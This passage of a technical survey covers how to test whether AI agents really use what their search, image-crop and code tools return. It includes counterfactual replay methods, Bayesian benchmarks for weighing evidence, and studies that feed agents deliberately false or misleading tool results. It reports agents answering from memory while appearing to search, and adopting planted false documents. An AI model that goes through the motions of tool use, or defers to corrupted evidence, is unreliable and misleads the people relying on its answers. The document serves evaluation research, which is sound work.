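Research agents choose their own searches, read the results and search again. They can also guess an answer from memory and look for a page that confirms it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that its model tends to rely on internal knowledge instead of searching extensively when given open-ended research questions. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), an agent had to look up entries in a paged encyclopedia. In most trials of one of the larger tests, it opened no content pages and produced plausible answers from memory.

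*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. Without a search tool, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The models' average score was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this restricted search.

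The paper concludes that agents use search largely to confirm what they already believe, but the fall in accuracy shows that search results also change their answers, even when the results are useless. If the agents had simply answered from memory, the missing documents would have made little difference. The remaining documents included some chosen to be misleading, which may have drawn the agents away from correct guesses.

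*DeepStress* (2026) went further and made all the relevant documents false. Agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older benchmark, but almost none on a version of BrowseComp. The paper suggests that models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, while the BrowseComp questions depend more on evidence. To test this, the researchers also gave each model the questions without a search tool or documents. They conclude that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without also running this test. Models can answer some BrowseComp questions from memory too. The six models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered about 20% to 45% of BrowseComp questions without searching.

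The agents' search histories give some support to the idea that they search for confirmation. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. After an agent retrieved a document supporting the correct answer, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. In *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged whether agents' reasoning reflected what they had just retrieved. Search-R1 scored 0.564 out of 1 on HotpotQA, and adding such judgements to the training reward raised scores by around 14%. Neither measure shows that answers depend on the retrieved documents, because an agent can repeat a document's contents and still answer from memory.

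To limit the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven, almost 17 points below GLM 5.1, but beat GLM 5.1 on LiveBrowseComp. The questions will need to be replaced regularly, since later models may learn the same facts in training.

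## Testing whether agents use what their tools return

An agent that searches, queries a database or runs code chooses much of its own evidence, and each result affects both its next tool call and its answer. Testers can intervene at three levels.

| Level | What the tester does | Access needed | What the measurement mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | Switches the tools off | Control of the agent's settings | The results' content, the act of calling, and the change of prompt |
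| Whole run | Replaces every result as the agent works | Control of what the tools return | Lost information and the agent's reactions to bad results |
| Single result | Replaces one result and keeps the earlier steps | A log of the run, plus answer probabilities or many reruns | Little if the tester reads the answer at once, but this misses effects on later steps |

An overseer can easily control what a tool returns when the tool runs on the overseer's own servers, even if the model is closed. This is much harder when the model's developer runs the tool, as with a built-in web search. If answer probabilities aren't available, the tester can run the agent to completion many times from the same point and count how often it makes each decision.

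### An audit of image tools

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. They used five benchmarks of questions about fine detail. One, V*, has 191 multiple-choice questions, such as what material a glove is made of.

The effect of tool access on accuracy ranged from a 21.3-point gain (Mini-o3 on the VisualProbe benchmark) to a 3.7-point loss (Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite). DeepEyes did no better with the tool on any benchmark.

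For the whole-run test, the researchers replaced every requested crop with a random one of the same shape. If a run used all 12 calls without answering, they marked it wrong. They then repeated the test on three models with a *forced answer*, telling the model at the limit that it had no calls left and must answer immediately. The table shows accuracy on V*.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls per question, real → random |
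|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not run | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not run | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not run | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question, and its accuracy didn't drop when the crops were random, so the content of the crops wasn't improving its accuracy. In one run, it guessed that a glove was rubber, zoomed in to confirm, received random colored pixels, and still concluded that the glove was rubber. Thyme's score also held steady, but this is much weaker evidence because Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, and the test could hardly affect the rest.

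Many of Mini-o3's errors with random crops were missing answers, because most of those runs hit the call limit. Forcing an answer recovered 13 of the 64 points Mini-o3 had lost and about two thirds of the points the two Qwen models had lost.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the remaining losses that the random crops deprived the models of useful evidence. Missing evidence can explain only a small part of Mini-o3's loss, because the model could see the full image throughout and scored 82.3% without any crops, only 5.5 points below its normal score. With random crops and a forced answer, it scored 51.2 points below normal. The prompts for these two tests also differed, but most of the gap between the scores probably arose because the wrong crops misled the model or disrupted its reasoning.

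The search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* showed the same pattern, scoring worse with useless search results than with no search tool.

The type of corruption also matters, and a plausible wrong result can evidently do more harm than an obvious fault. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when every crop came back black, about twice its score with random crops. In one run with black crops, it described the black image as a technical issue and answered from the original picture.

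### Visual Evidence Gain

To measure the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues read the model's answer probabilities before the call, after the real crop, and after a substitute crop from elsewhere in the image. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, so that $g$ lies between −1 and 1. *Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) is the rise in $g$ after the real crop minus the rise after the substitute:

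$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{sub}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{sub}}.$$

The score before the call cancels out, so VEG is the score after the real crop minus the score after the substitute. A positive VEG therefore doesn't prove that the real crop helped. If $g$ is 0.9 before the call, 0.9 after the real crop and 0.4 after the substitute, VEG is 0.5 even though the real crop added nothing, because the substitute lowered the score.

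Reading the answer immediately also leaves out any reasoning that the crop sets off.

| V* results | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise after real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise after substitute | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with VEG beyond 0.1 in either direction | 13% | 34% | 29% |
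| Calls with $g$ already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| VEG in the remaining calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have similar averages for different reasons. Most of DeepEyes's crops made almost no difference, while Mini-o3's often had an effect, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The average value of Mini-o3's crops fell from 0.104 for the first call in a run to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls.

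Part of DeepEyes's large rise after a substitute crop may be an artifact of the measurement. The tester takes the first measurement by asking the model for an answer when it was about to call its tool, and the model's answer probabilities may be unusually poor at that point.

Wang and colleagues count a model as saturated when $g$ is already above 0.95, and argue that a further call can then contribute almost nothing. That is true of the rise after the real crop, which can't exceed 0.05, but VEG has no such limit because a misleading substitute could lower the score sharply. VEG averaged about zero on saturated calls for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, so a wrong crop didn't usually reduce confidence in a correct answer right away. Qwen3-VL-8B was saturated on 64% of its calls but still fell to 30.4% in the whole-run test. Much of that drop must therefore have happened later, as the model kept requesting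 crops.

#### What a gain near zero can mean

A model can have a VEG of zero without ignoring its crops, because it still has the full image. If the glove is already recognizable as rubber in that image, a close-up adds nothing. To check whether the crops are redundant or ignored, a tester could edit the crop so that it shows a leather glove, or shrink the full image until the glove is unreadable and then supply the real crop. A model that uses its crops should respond to at least one of these changes.

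The substitute crop may also contain the answer. If a quarter of the random crops include the glove and work as well as the requested one, the measured gain is only three quarters of the gain over crops without the glove. Wang and colleagues average over three random crops per call, which reduces noise but not this bias. Discarding any substitute that overlaps the relevant object would remove the bias.

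VEG keeps the call fixed, so it equals the natural indirect effect only if the call doesn't change how much the crop helps and a random crop has the same effect as no crop, neither of which is safe to assume.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a related score for models that drive cars or control robots. They replace the camera image with a black frame and measure how much the log-probability of the correct action falls. This shows the effect of having an image at all, rather than the effect of what the image contains.

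### Which runs produced the accuracy gain

Wang and colleagues also sorted every run into one of four groups:

1. If the model made no call, the run is *No-call*.
2. If $g$ was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01, it is *Calling Without Looking*.
3. If the model kept calling after $g$ had passed 0.95, or hit the call limit, it is *Looking Without Planning*.
4. Any other run is *Calibrated*.

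The table shows each group's share of the runs on V* and, in brackets, how many percentage points it contributed to the accuracy gain from the tool.

| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
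| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

They conclude that the Calibrated runs, a minority, produce most of the gain, so the overall gain wrongly suggests that effective tool use is widespread. Qwen3-VL-8B fits this description well. Its Calibrated runs were 36.2 points more accurate than its answers to the same questions without the tool, while its Calling Without Looking runs showed no gain.

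Mini-o3 doesn't fit this pattern well. The tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points in its Calibrated runs, 5.5 in Calling Without Looking and 5.9 in Looking Without Planning. The Calibrated group contributes the most to the gain, mainly because it is the largest group. When Wang and colleagues lowered the saturation threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the Calibrated group's contribution fell to 2.0 of the 5.5 points.

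The result is also partly built into the definitions, because both $g$ and VEG use the correct answer. If a useless tool's crops pushed the model towards the right answer in half of the runs and away from it in the other half, the overall gain would be zero. But the helped runs would mostly count as Calibrated and the others as Calling Without Looking, so the first group would show a gain and the second a matching loss.

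The name "Calling Without Looking" can also be wrong. A run whose only crop lowers $g$ by 0.5 falls in this group, even though the crop strongly affected the answer. This probably happened with Qwen3-VL-8B, because even the best crop in its incorrect runs had an average VEG of −0.43.

An analysis would avoid both problems if it sorted runs by how far the crop moved the answer in either direction, then measured accuracy on separate runs of the same questions. The single-crop results don't depend on the grouping, so they are still evidence that DeepEyes gained little from its crops.

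### Separating the format, the call and the result

Describing a tool in the prompt can affect a model even if the model never uses the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured accuracy on six image benchmarks with no mention of a crop tool, with the tool described but forbidden, and with the tool available.

| Model | No mention | Described but forbidden | Available |
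|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

The tool appears to help Qwen3-VL by 8.2 points against the first baseline and 21.2 against the second. Anyone testing a whole tool therefore has to specify what "off" means. For a team deciding whether to remove a tool, the right baseline is a prompt that doesn't mention the tool.

#### What training with tools improves

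Ma and colleagues then trained both models with the tool available, rewarding only correct final answers. Much of the improvement remained when they took the tool away. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% without the tool, compared with 64.4% for an otherwise identical model trained without it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 68.1% and 67.8%.

They attribute 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% of the change in Qwen3-VL to the tool. The measure adds up changes in either direction, so these percentages are not shares of the accuracy gain. Qwen3-VL's advantage from having the tool shrank because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

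The two remaining kinds of failure need different remedies. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, with or without the tool. The model didn't call the tool on 271 of these, and when they sampled 100 of the 271, they judged that it should have done so on 82. On the other 99 questions, the model called the tool, but the crop it returned was wrong for 52 and correct but still hard to read for 10. For the remaining 37, the crop showed enough to answer, and only these are clear failures to use what the tool returned.

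Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to call tools without using the results, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the cropped image the tool returned. They didn't test this by varying the reward. Ma and colleagues tried adding a bonus for calling the tool, which mainly changed how often the model called it.

#### Removing the call or the result

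Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that write and run code to process images. They edited finished runs to remove either the tool call or its result, then asked for a new final answer. DeepEyesV2's accuracy on MathVerse, a geometry and algebra benchmark, shows why the effects of the call and the result are hard to separate.

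| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 48.6% | 48.0% |
| Real result | 40.2% | 52.2% |

The result raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the call was included and lowered it by 8.4 points when the call was absent. The drop probably came from giving the model output with no call before it, so the "no call" column is a poor measure of how useful the information was.

Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2 depends more on the format of the call and Thyme more on the returned result. The evidence about Thyme is thin because they list only 16 Thyme runs with tool calls on chart questions, compared with 7,499 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. Removing the call or result could therefore have affected only a tiny share of Thyme's answers. But removing the call changed whether Thyme's answer was correct on 3.7% of chart questions, so most of those changes must have come from something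 else, such as random variation.

They also report that for 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of two models without tools also got the right answer. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Combining the two models' successes can make the overlap higher than it would be for either model alone. If each solved 80% independently, together they would solve $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$. The overlap is strong evidence that few of these problems require the tools, but it doesn't show how either agent reached its answers.

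#### Text agents with a calculator or search

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added one part of the tool system at a time. They tested agents on arithmetic word problems and questions about several documents, with distracting text added to both. The agents had a calculator for the arithmetic and search and reading tools for the documents.

| Accuracy | Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | Documents, Qwen3-4B | Documents, GPT-4.1-mini |
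|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4% | 90.7% | 74.8% | 87.1% |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.8% | 86.8% | 70.9% | 85.7% |
| Tool with useless replies | 30.6% | 48.8% | 56.7% | 84.9% |
| Working tool | 52.1% | 76.6% | 72.3% | 86.4% |
| Tool that returns the correct answer | 89.2% | 82.2% | 93.1% | 91.7% |

The working tools never beat ordinary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a "tool-use tax". For Qwen3-4B on arithmetic, they attribute a loss of 54.2 points to the procedure of calling tools and a recovery of 21.4 points to the calculator's results. But the 54.2 points also include the harm done by useless replies, so this split also depends on what replaces the calculator's results.

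GPT-4.1-mini gained only 1.6 points from real search results, but its prompt already contained the documents, so search could provide little new information. The small gain doesn't show that the model would ignore a search result that did contain something new.

The last row is a useful positive control. An agent that always called the tool and copied its reply would score 100%, but GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2% on arithmetic. In about two thirds of Qwen3-4B's remaining errors, the tool's final output was correct but the agent gave a different answer. These cases made up about 7% of all the arithmetic questions.

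### Replaying a text agent's run

Ordinary logs can't show how an agent would have responded to a different tool result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) proves that logs can identify the effect of an agent's action, given the steps before it, because the agent samples its actions at random. Tool results don't have this random variation. The same query to the same database returns the same row, so the tester has to overwrite the returned row to see how the agent responds to a different one.

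1. **Choose the result to test and cut the log just after its call.** Discard everything the agent wrote later. Wang and colleagues rejected a full replay with altered images because the agent's later reasoning had already drawn on the real ones.

2. **Restore the earlier steps from the log.** The agent's conversation and the outside state, such as files and database rows, must both match that moment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the two together without running the tools again. The system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts the software and supplies recorded results, but stops if a new call doesn't match the recorded one.

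3. **Measure how exact the restoration is.** *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes existing replay tools, including Shah's Causal Agent Replay, for not reporting this.

4. **Write a replacement and a sham edit.** *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) avoids deleting whole steps because the agent then faces a history unlike any it would normally meet. Replacing the result keeps the history normal.

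5. **Run three branches from the same point.** One gets the original result, one the sham and one the replacement. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a similar design with intact, altered and restored versions, and its software confirms that each change took effect.

6. **Decide what later calls will return.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that changing one step can invalidate some of the recorded results after it. The tester can reuse those that don't depend on the change, but must simulate the rest to agree with the replacement.

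7. **Record the outcome at two points.** The agent's preference right after the result shows its direct effect. The final action also includes the effect of everything the agent did next.

The branch with the original result matters because agents act differently from run to run even when nothing changes. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), replayed actions returned the recorded exit code in all but one of 11,702 cases. Yet when the smaller of two models continued from an early point in its own run, its later actions differed substantially from the originals, by 0.634 on a scale where 0 means identical. For the larger model, the difference was 0.192.

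Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead compared each run with a document deleted against the agent's original run. They used temperature zero, which limits random variation but doesn't eliminate it. The median deletion didn't change the answer's score, the quality of the next search or the number of turns, so even slight remaining variation could account for a noticeable share of the documents that seemed to matter.

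Each type of tool has its own way of leaking the original result:

| Tool | Replacement | Sham edit | Likely leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Change a date in a passage, its title and its preview | Change an unrelated date | Another passage repeats the original |
| Database | Change one field and any fields that depend on it | Change a field that the decision doesn't use | A second query returns the original row |
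| Code | Change the printed total from 412 to 457 | Change the printed running time | The real total is still in the program's memory |

For search agents, the tester can also keep the retrieved pages fixed and change only which passages the agent receives, as *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) does. This distinguishes failing to find the right page from failing to give the agent the relevant part of it.

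#### A worked substitution

Suppose the shop has 200 logged claims in which the delivery tool returned "lost in transit". The tester restores each claim to the moment after the lookup and runs every branch five times. A simulated payment tool records refunds without sending money. If the agent asks for the courier's photo, a simulated tool returns "no photo available" in every branch.

| Branch | Record returned | Refund approved | Agent repeats the lookup |
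|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lost in transit, last scan May 3, Leeds depot | 91% | 2% |
| Sham | Lost in transit, last scan May 3, Derby depot | 89% | 3% |
| Replacement | Delivered May 5, signed for at the door | 34% | 21% |

The change of status lowers approvals by 89 − 34 = 55 points, and the editing itself accounts for about 2. These figures include the effects of later steps. To find the direct effect, the tester makes the agent decide as soon as it receives the record. If it then approves 86% of claims with the sham record and 42% with the replacement, the direct effect is 44 points, and the other 11 probably come from what the agent does next. (Forcing an early decision can itself change the agent's behavior, so the split is approximate.)

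The simulated delivery tool must return the edited record every time, because repeated lookups could otherwise ruin the test. If a second lookup queried the real database, it would return "lost in transit" in the 21% of runs that make one. If all those runs then switched from rejection to approval, approvals in the replacement branch would rise from 34% to 55%, and the measured effect of the status would shrink from 55 points to 34.

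## Judging how far an output should follow the evidence

In the worked substitution, changing a record from "lost" to "delivered" lowered the refund agent's approvals by 55 points. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how often the delivery tool is wrong. An agent that followed every record without exercising any judgement would have scored close to 100 points, the highest possible dependence.

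Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found agents close to that extreme. They gave the model Qwen2.5-7B a graph neural network as a tool for sorting research papers into 40 subject areas. The network predicts a paper's subject partly from the papers linked to it by citations. The agent's answers matched the network's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The tool also offered an anomaly score, meant to flag papers the network had probably misjudged, but in 83% of cases the agent made one call, read the label and never requested the score.

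High agreement with the network isn't a mistake in itself. Following it was usually sensible, because the agent got only 16% to 42% of papers right without a tool, compared with 30% to 71% for the network. Wang and Vemuri estimate that the agent lost 12 to 22 points by deferring, which is the gain from always picking the best answer among three versions of the agent. That comparison uses the answer key, so the gain includes the other versions' lucky guesses. The selection methods Wang and Vemuri built from information available at the time recovered at most about a third of the gain. The unread anomaly score is better evidence of poor judgement, although the prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering.

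### The Bayesian standard

Suppose the complaint and order history make it 90% likely that the courier lost the parcel, which is odds of 9 to 1. The tool then returns "delivered". If it returns the right status for 90% of lost parcels and 90% of delivered ones, it is nine times as likely to return "delivered" for a delivered parcel as for a lost one. Bayes' rule divides the odds by nine, which makes them even. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the odds go from 9 to 1 in favor of loss to 11 to 1 in favor of delivery, so delivery is about 92% likely. In symbols, with $r$ for the tool's reliability,

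$$\frac{P(\text{lost} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{delivered} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{lost})}{P(\text{delivered})} \times \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The same calculation shows how far the agent's belief should move in a dependence test. A "lost" record from the 90% tool would have raised the probability of loss to 98.8%, so switching the record between "delivered" and "lost" should move the agent's belief by about 49 percentage points. With the 99% tool, the switch should move it by about 92 points.

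Decisions change more abruptly than beliefs. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, state that an agent choosing between two answers should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the agent's confidence in its current answer. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore always overrule a tool that is 85% reliable and always follow one that is 95% reliable. This rule assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If rejecting an honest customer's claim of non-delivery costs the shop four times as much as paying a false one, the agent should reject a claim only when delivery is more than 80% likely.

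The arithmetic also assumes that there are two possible answers, that the tool's reliability $r$ is known, and that its errors are independent of whether the prior is right. With more options, a faulty tool could return any of several wrong answers, so it is less likely to return any particular one by mistake. For four options with evenly spread errors, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) derives the rise in the log-odds of the reported answer as $\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$. This is zero when the tool is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

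A single reliability figure can also hide unequal error rates. If couriers often mark lost parcels as delivered but rarely mark delivered parcels as lost, a "delivered" record deserves less weight than a "lost" one. And if the figure means that 90% of "delivered" records on similar claims were correct, it already includes the prior, and delivery is 90% likely.

Independence matters most when several pieces of evidence agree. Suppose one "delivered" record from a 90% reliable tool makes delivery 50% likely. A second such record from a separate 90% reliable tool with unrelated errors would raise that to 90%, but if the second tool merely copies the first, delivery stays at 50%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) analyzes the case where a source's reliability is uncertain. Even separate observations from that source count for less than independent ones, because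 a bad source tends to be bad each time. For example, if a source is equally likely to be 99% or 50% reliable, its first report multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and a second, matching report by only about 1.7.

The prior needs checking too, because a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a component trained to estimate the probability that an answer was right gave an average estimate of 0.49 on a new dataset, where only 18% of answers were right. A tester should base the prior on the system's accuracy in blind runs, not on its stated confidence.

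### Varying the reliability

Often nobody knows how reliable a tool is. A tester can still keep the tool's answer fixed, vary what the agent learns about its reliability, and check that the response changes in the right direction. For an agent that starts out 90% sure of "lost" and receives a "delivered" record, the results should look like this:

| Tool's reliability | Correct belief in "delivered" | Likelier answer | Agent that copies | Agent that ignores |
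|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | lost | delivered | lost |
| 75% | 25% | lost | delivered | lost |
| 90% | 50% | tie | delivered | lost |
| 99% | 92% | delivered | delivered | lost |

The tester can state the source's reliability or demonstrate it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) states it, giving the source's accuracy on independently checked earlier tasks as either 95% or 55%. To demonstrate it, the tester could show the agent ten old claims with the tool's records and the true outcomes, with nine records right in one version and five in the other. Because ten cases leave a lot of doubt, an agent with no earlier opinion of the tool should estimate its reliability at about 83% after seeing nine correct records. If the agent was 90% confident in its answer beforehand, it should still keep that answer when the tool contradicts it.

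Small models respond far too weakly to the stated reliability of a source. Guo and colleagues added a hint from a "predictor" to multiple-choice questions and stated how accurate the predictor was. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the hinted answer, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was zero, which should have ruled that answer out. They moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was stated plainly.

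Somewhat larger models did little better in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). Yang, Song and colleagues rewrote search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, attached a reliability score, and told six models to take the score into account. The models adopted the wrong answer 71.5% of the time with a score of 0.10 and 73.7% of the time with a score of 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" made slightly more difference, at 70.3% and 74.9%, and all six models adopted the wrong answer more often when the label was "High".

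Training can make a model follow evidence more often without making it better at judging which evidence to follow. When Yang and Yeung increased the weight on following reliable sources, Qwen2.5-7B went from following them 0% of the time to 97%. Over the same range, the rate at which it rejected a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. Training on examples that varied both the source's reliability and the strength of the prior worked much better, raising the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. However, the trained model relied on the reliability figure in the source's own message, not on a separate audit of the source's record. A reliability test should therefore include cases where the two disagree.

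A small response to new evidence can be correct. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses. The odds Claude Opus 5 gave typically moved towards the truth by a factor of about 1.4, while those from Qwen3 without reasoning moved by about 2.7. A model that already knew some of the findings would have had less reason to change its odds.

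### Evidence against memory

A test that supplies only wrong documents is easy to pass by ignoring documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore measured both errors. They call it context bias when a model follows a wrong document although its own answer was right, and prior bias when it keeps a wrong answer although the document is right. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. These are the results for three of their six models:

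| Model | Document right, memory wrong: follows document | Document wrong, memory right: follows document | Document wrong, memory right: keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% |

Models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth and when they were more confident in their own answer. Both tendencies are roughly what Bayes' rule recommends. Without a document, for example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. (The correct dose was 30 mg.)

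Newer models still follow wrong documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models tested followed the false sentence less often on well-known subjects. Many of the questions were about obscure subjects, such as who directed a little-known film, and accepting the sentence is reasonable when a model hasn't learned the answer.

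Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by looking separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without tools. On 90 questions, four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted a false search result about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time when they had been right without it.

Even this *override rate* doesn't measure only bad judgement, because the agent can't tell which of its own answers are right. In another of the tests, agents answered questions about long documents using a report from a second model that had read them. False claims in the reports overrode 91.9% of the agents' correct answers. But the agents scored only 40% on their own and 99% with honest reports, so trusting the reports was the right policy, and a Bayesian reasoner with those odds would also have been misled.

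When the researchers made absurd swaps in search results, such as replacing the German chancellor's name with "11", the 14 models in the main test still adopted the false value 12.6% of the time. These errors are harder to excuse, because no track record could make such values plausible.

Making a system less likely to adopt false evidence can also make it less accurate when the evidence is correct. An instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge lowered adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption only to 70.0% and left accuracy unchanged. Like ClashEval, *FutureBench* (2026) tests for both errors, and it adds questions about new events so that later models can't have memorized the answers.

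### When the answer survives a wrong result

An agent may also receive a false result, discover the error and still give the right answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool result that the answer relied on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. It altered 3,175 runs, and 87.5% of those judged still ended with the correct answer. In 54.8% of judged runs, the agent answered correctly without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong, which leaves 32.7% in which it answered correctly and did say so. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

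A flip rate would count the 87.5% as showing no dependence. Many of those runs may have been healthy corrections, since every later call was unaltered and could supply the right fact again. In some, the model may have ignored the evidence and answered from memory, which models can do for many HotpotQA questions. The final answer is the same in both cases, so the tester needs to record more of each run to tell them apart.

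| What to record | Correction | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Calls after the false result | Repeats the lookup or tries another source | Carries on as before |
| Probability of the original answer | Drops, then recovers after the check | Barely moves |
| Final message | May mention the conflict | Doesn't mention it |
| Rerun in which the checks return the same false result | Often changes the answer or reports doubt | Keeps the answer |

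An agent with a well-founded 99% prior would also barely update on new evidence. To distinguish it from an agent that neglects evidence, the tester can supply correct evidence on questions that the agent gets wrong in blind runs. The neglectful agent will keep its answers on those questions too.

Further checks help only if the agent uses what they return. In one group of mathematics trials in *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents succeeded in all 37 cases where they checked a corrupted result and in 6 of the 17 where they didn't, though the problems they checked may also have been easier. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, describes a run in which the agent fetched the correct value again but later overwrote it in its reasoning. The tester should therefore record the check and the final use of its result separately.

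Tao and Yin (2026) make this distinction for data-analysis agents in *When Tools Silently Lie*. They altered a tool's reply, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but left the source table correct. The success rates of three GPT-based agents fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. A second attempt helped even without an instruction to verify, because only the first reply was false. A tester who adds both a second attempt and an instruction to verify therefore can't credit the instruction with the whole improvement. When later replies could also be false, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer.

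Tests that count how often an agent reports a conflict need a baseline, because some agents also object to good evidence. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a set of multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error message and 58.8% of cases with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases with no introduced fault, partly because the tasks produced real errors. An agent's silence is also weak evidence that it overlooked a problem, because *When Tools Lie* points out that some agents recompute the right answer without saying so.

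### Scoring both errors

The fairest cases to score are those where the evidence points to a different answer from the one the system gave in the blind run. Each of these cases has one of four outcomes.

| | Follows the evidence | Doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence right | Good use | Neglect |
| Evidence wrong | Over-deference | Good resistance |

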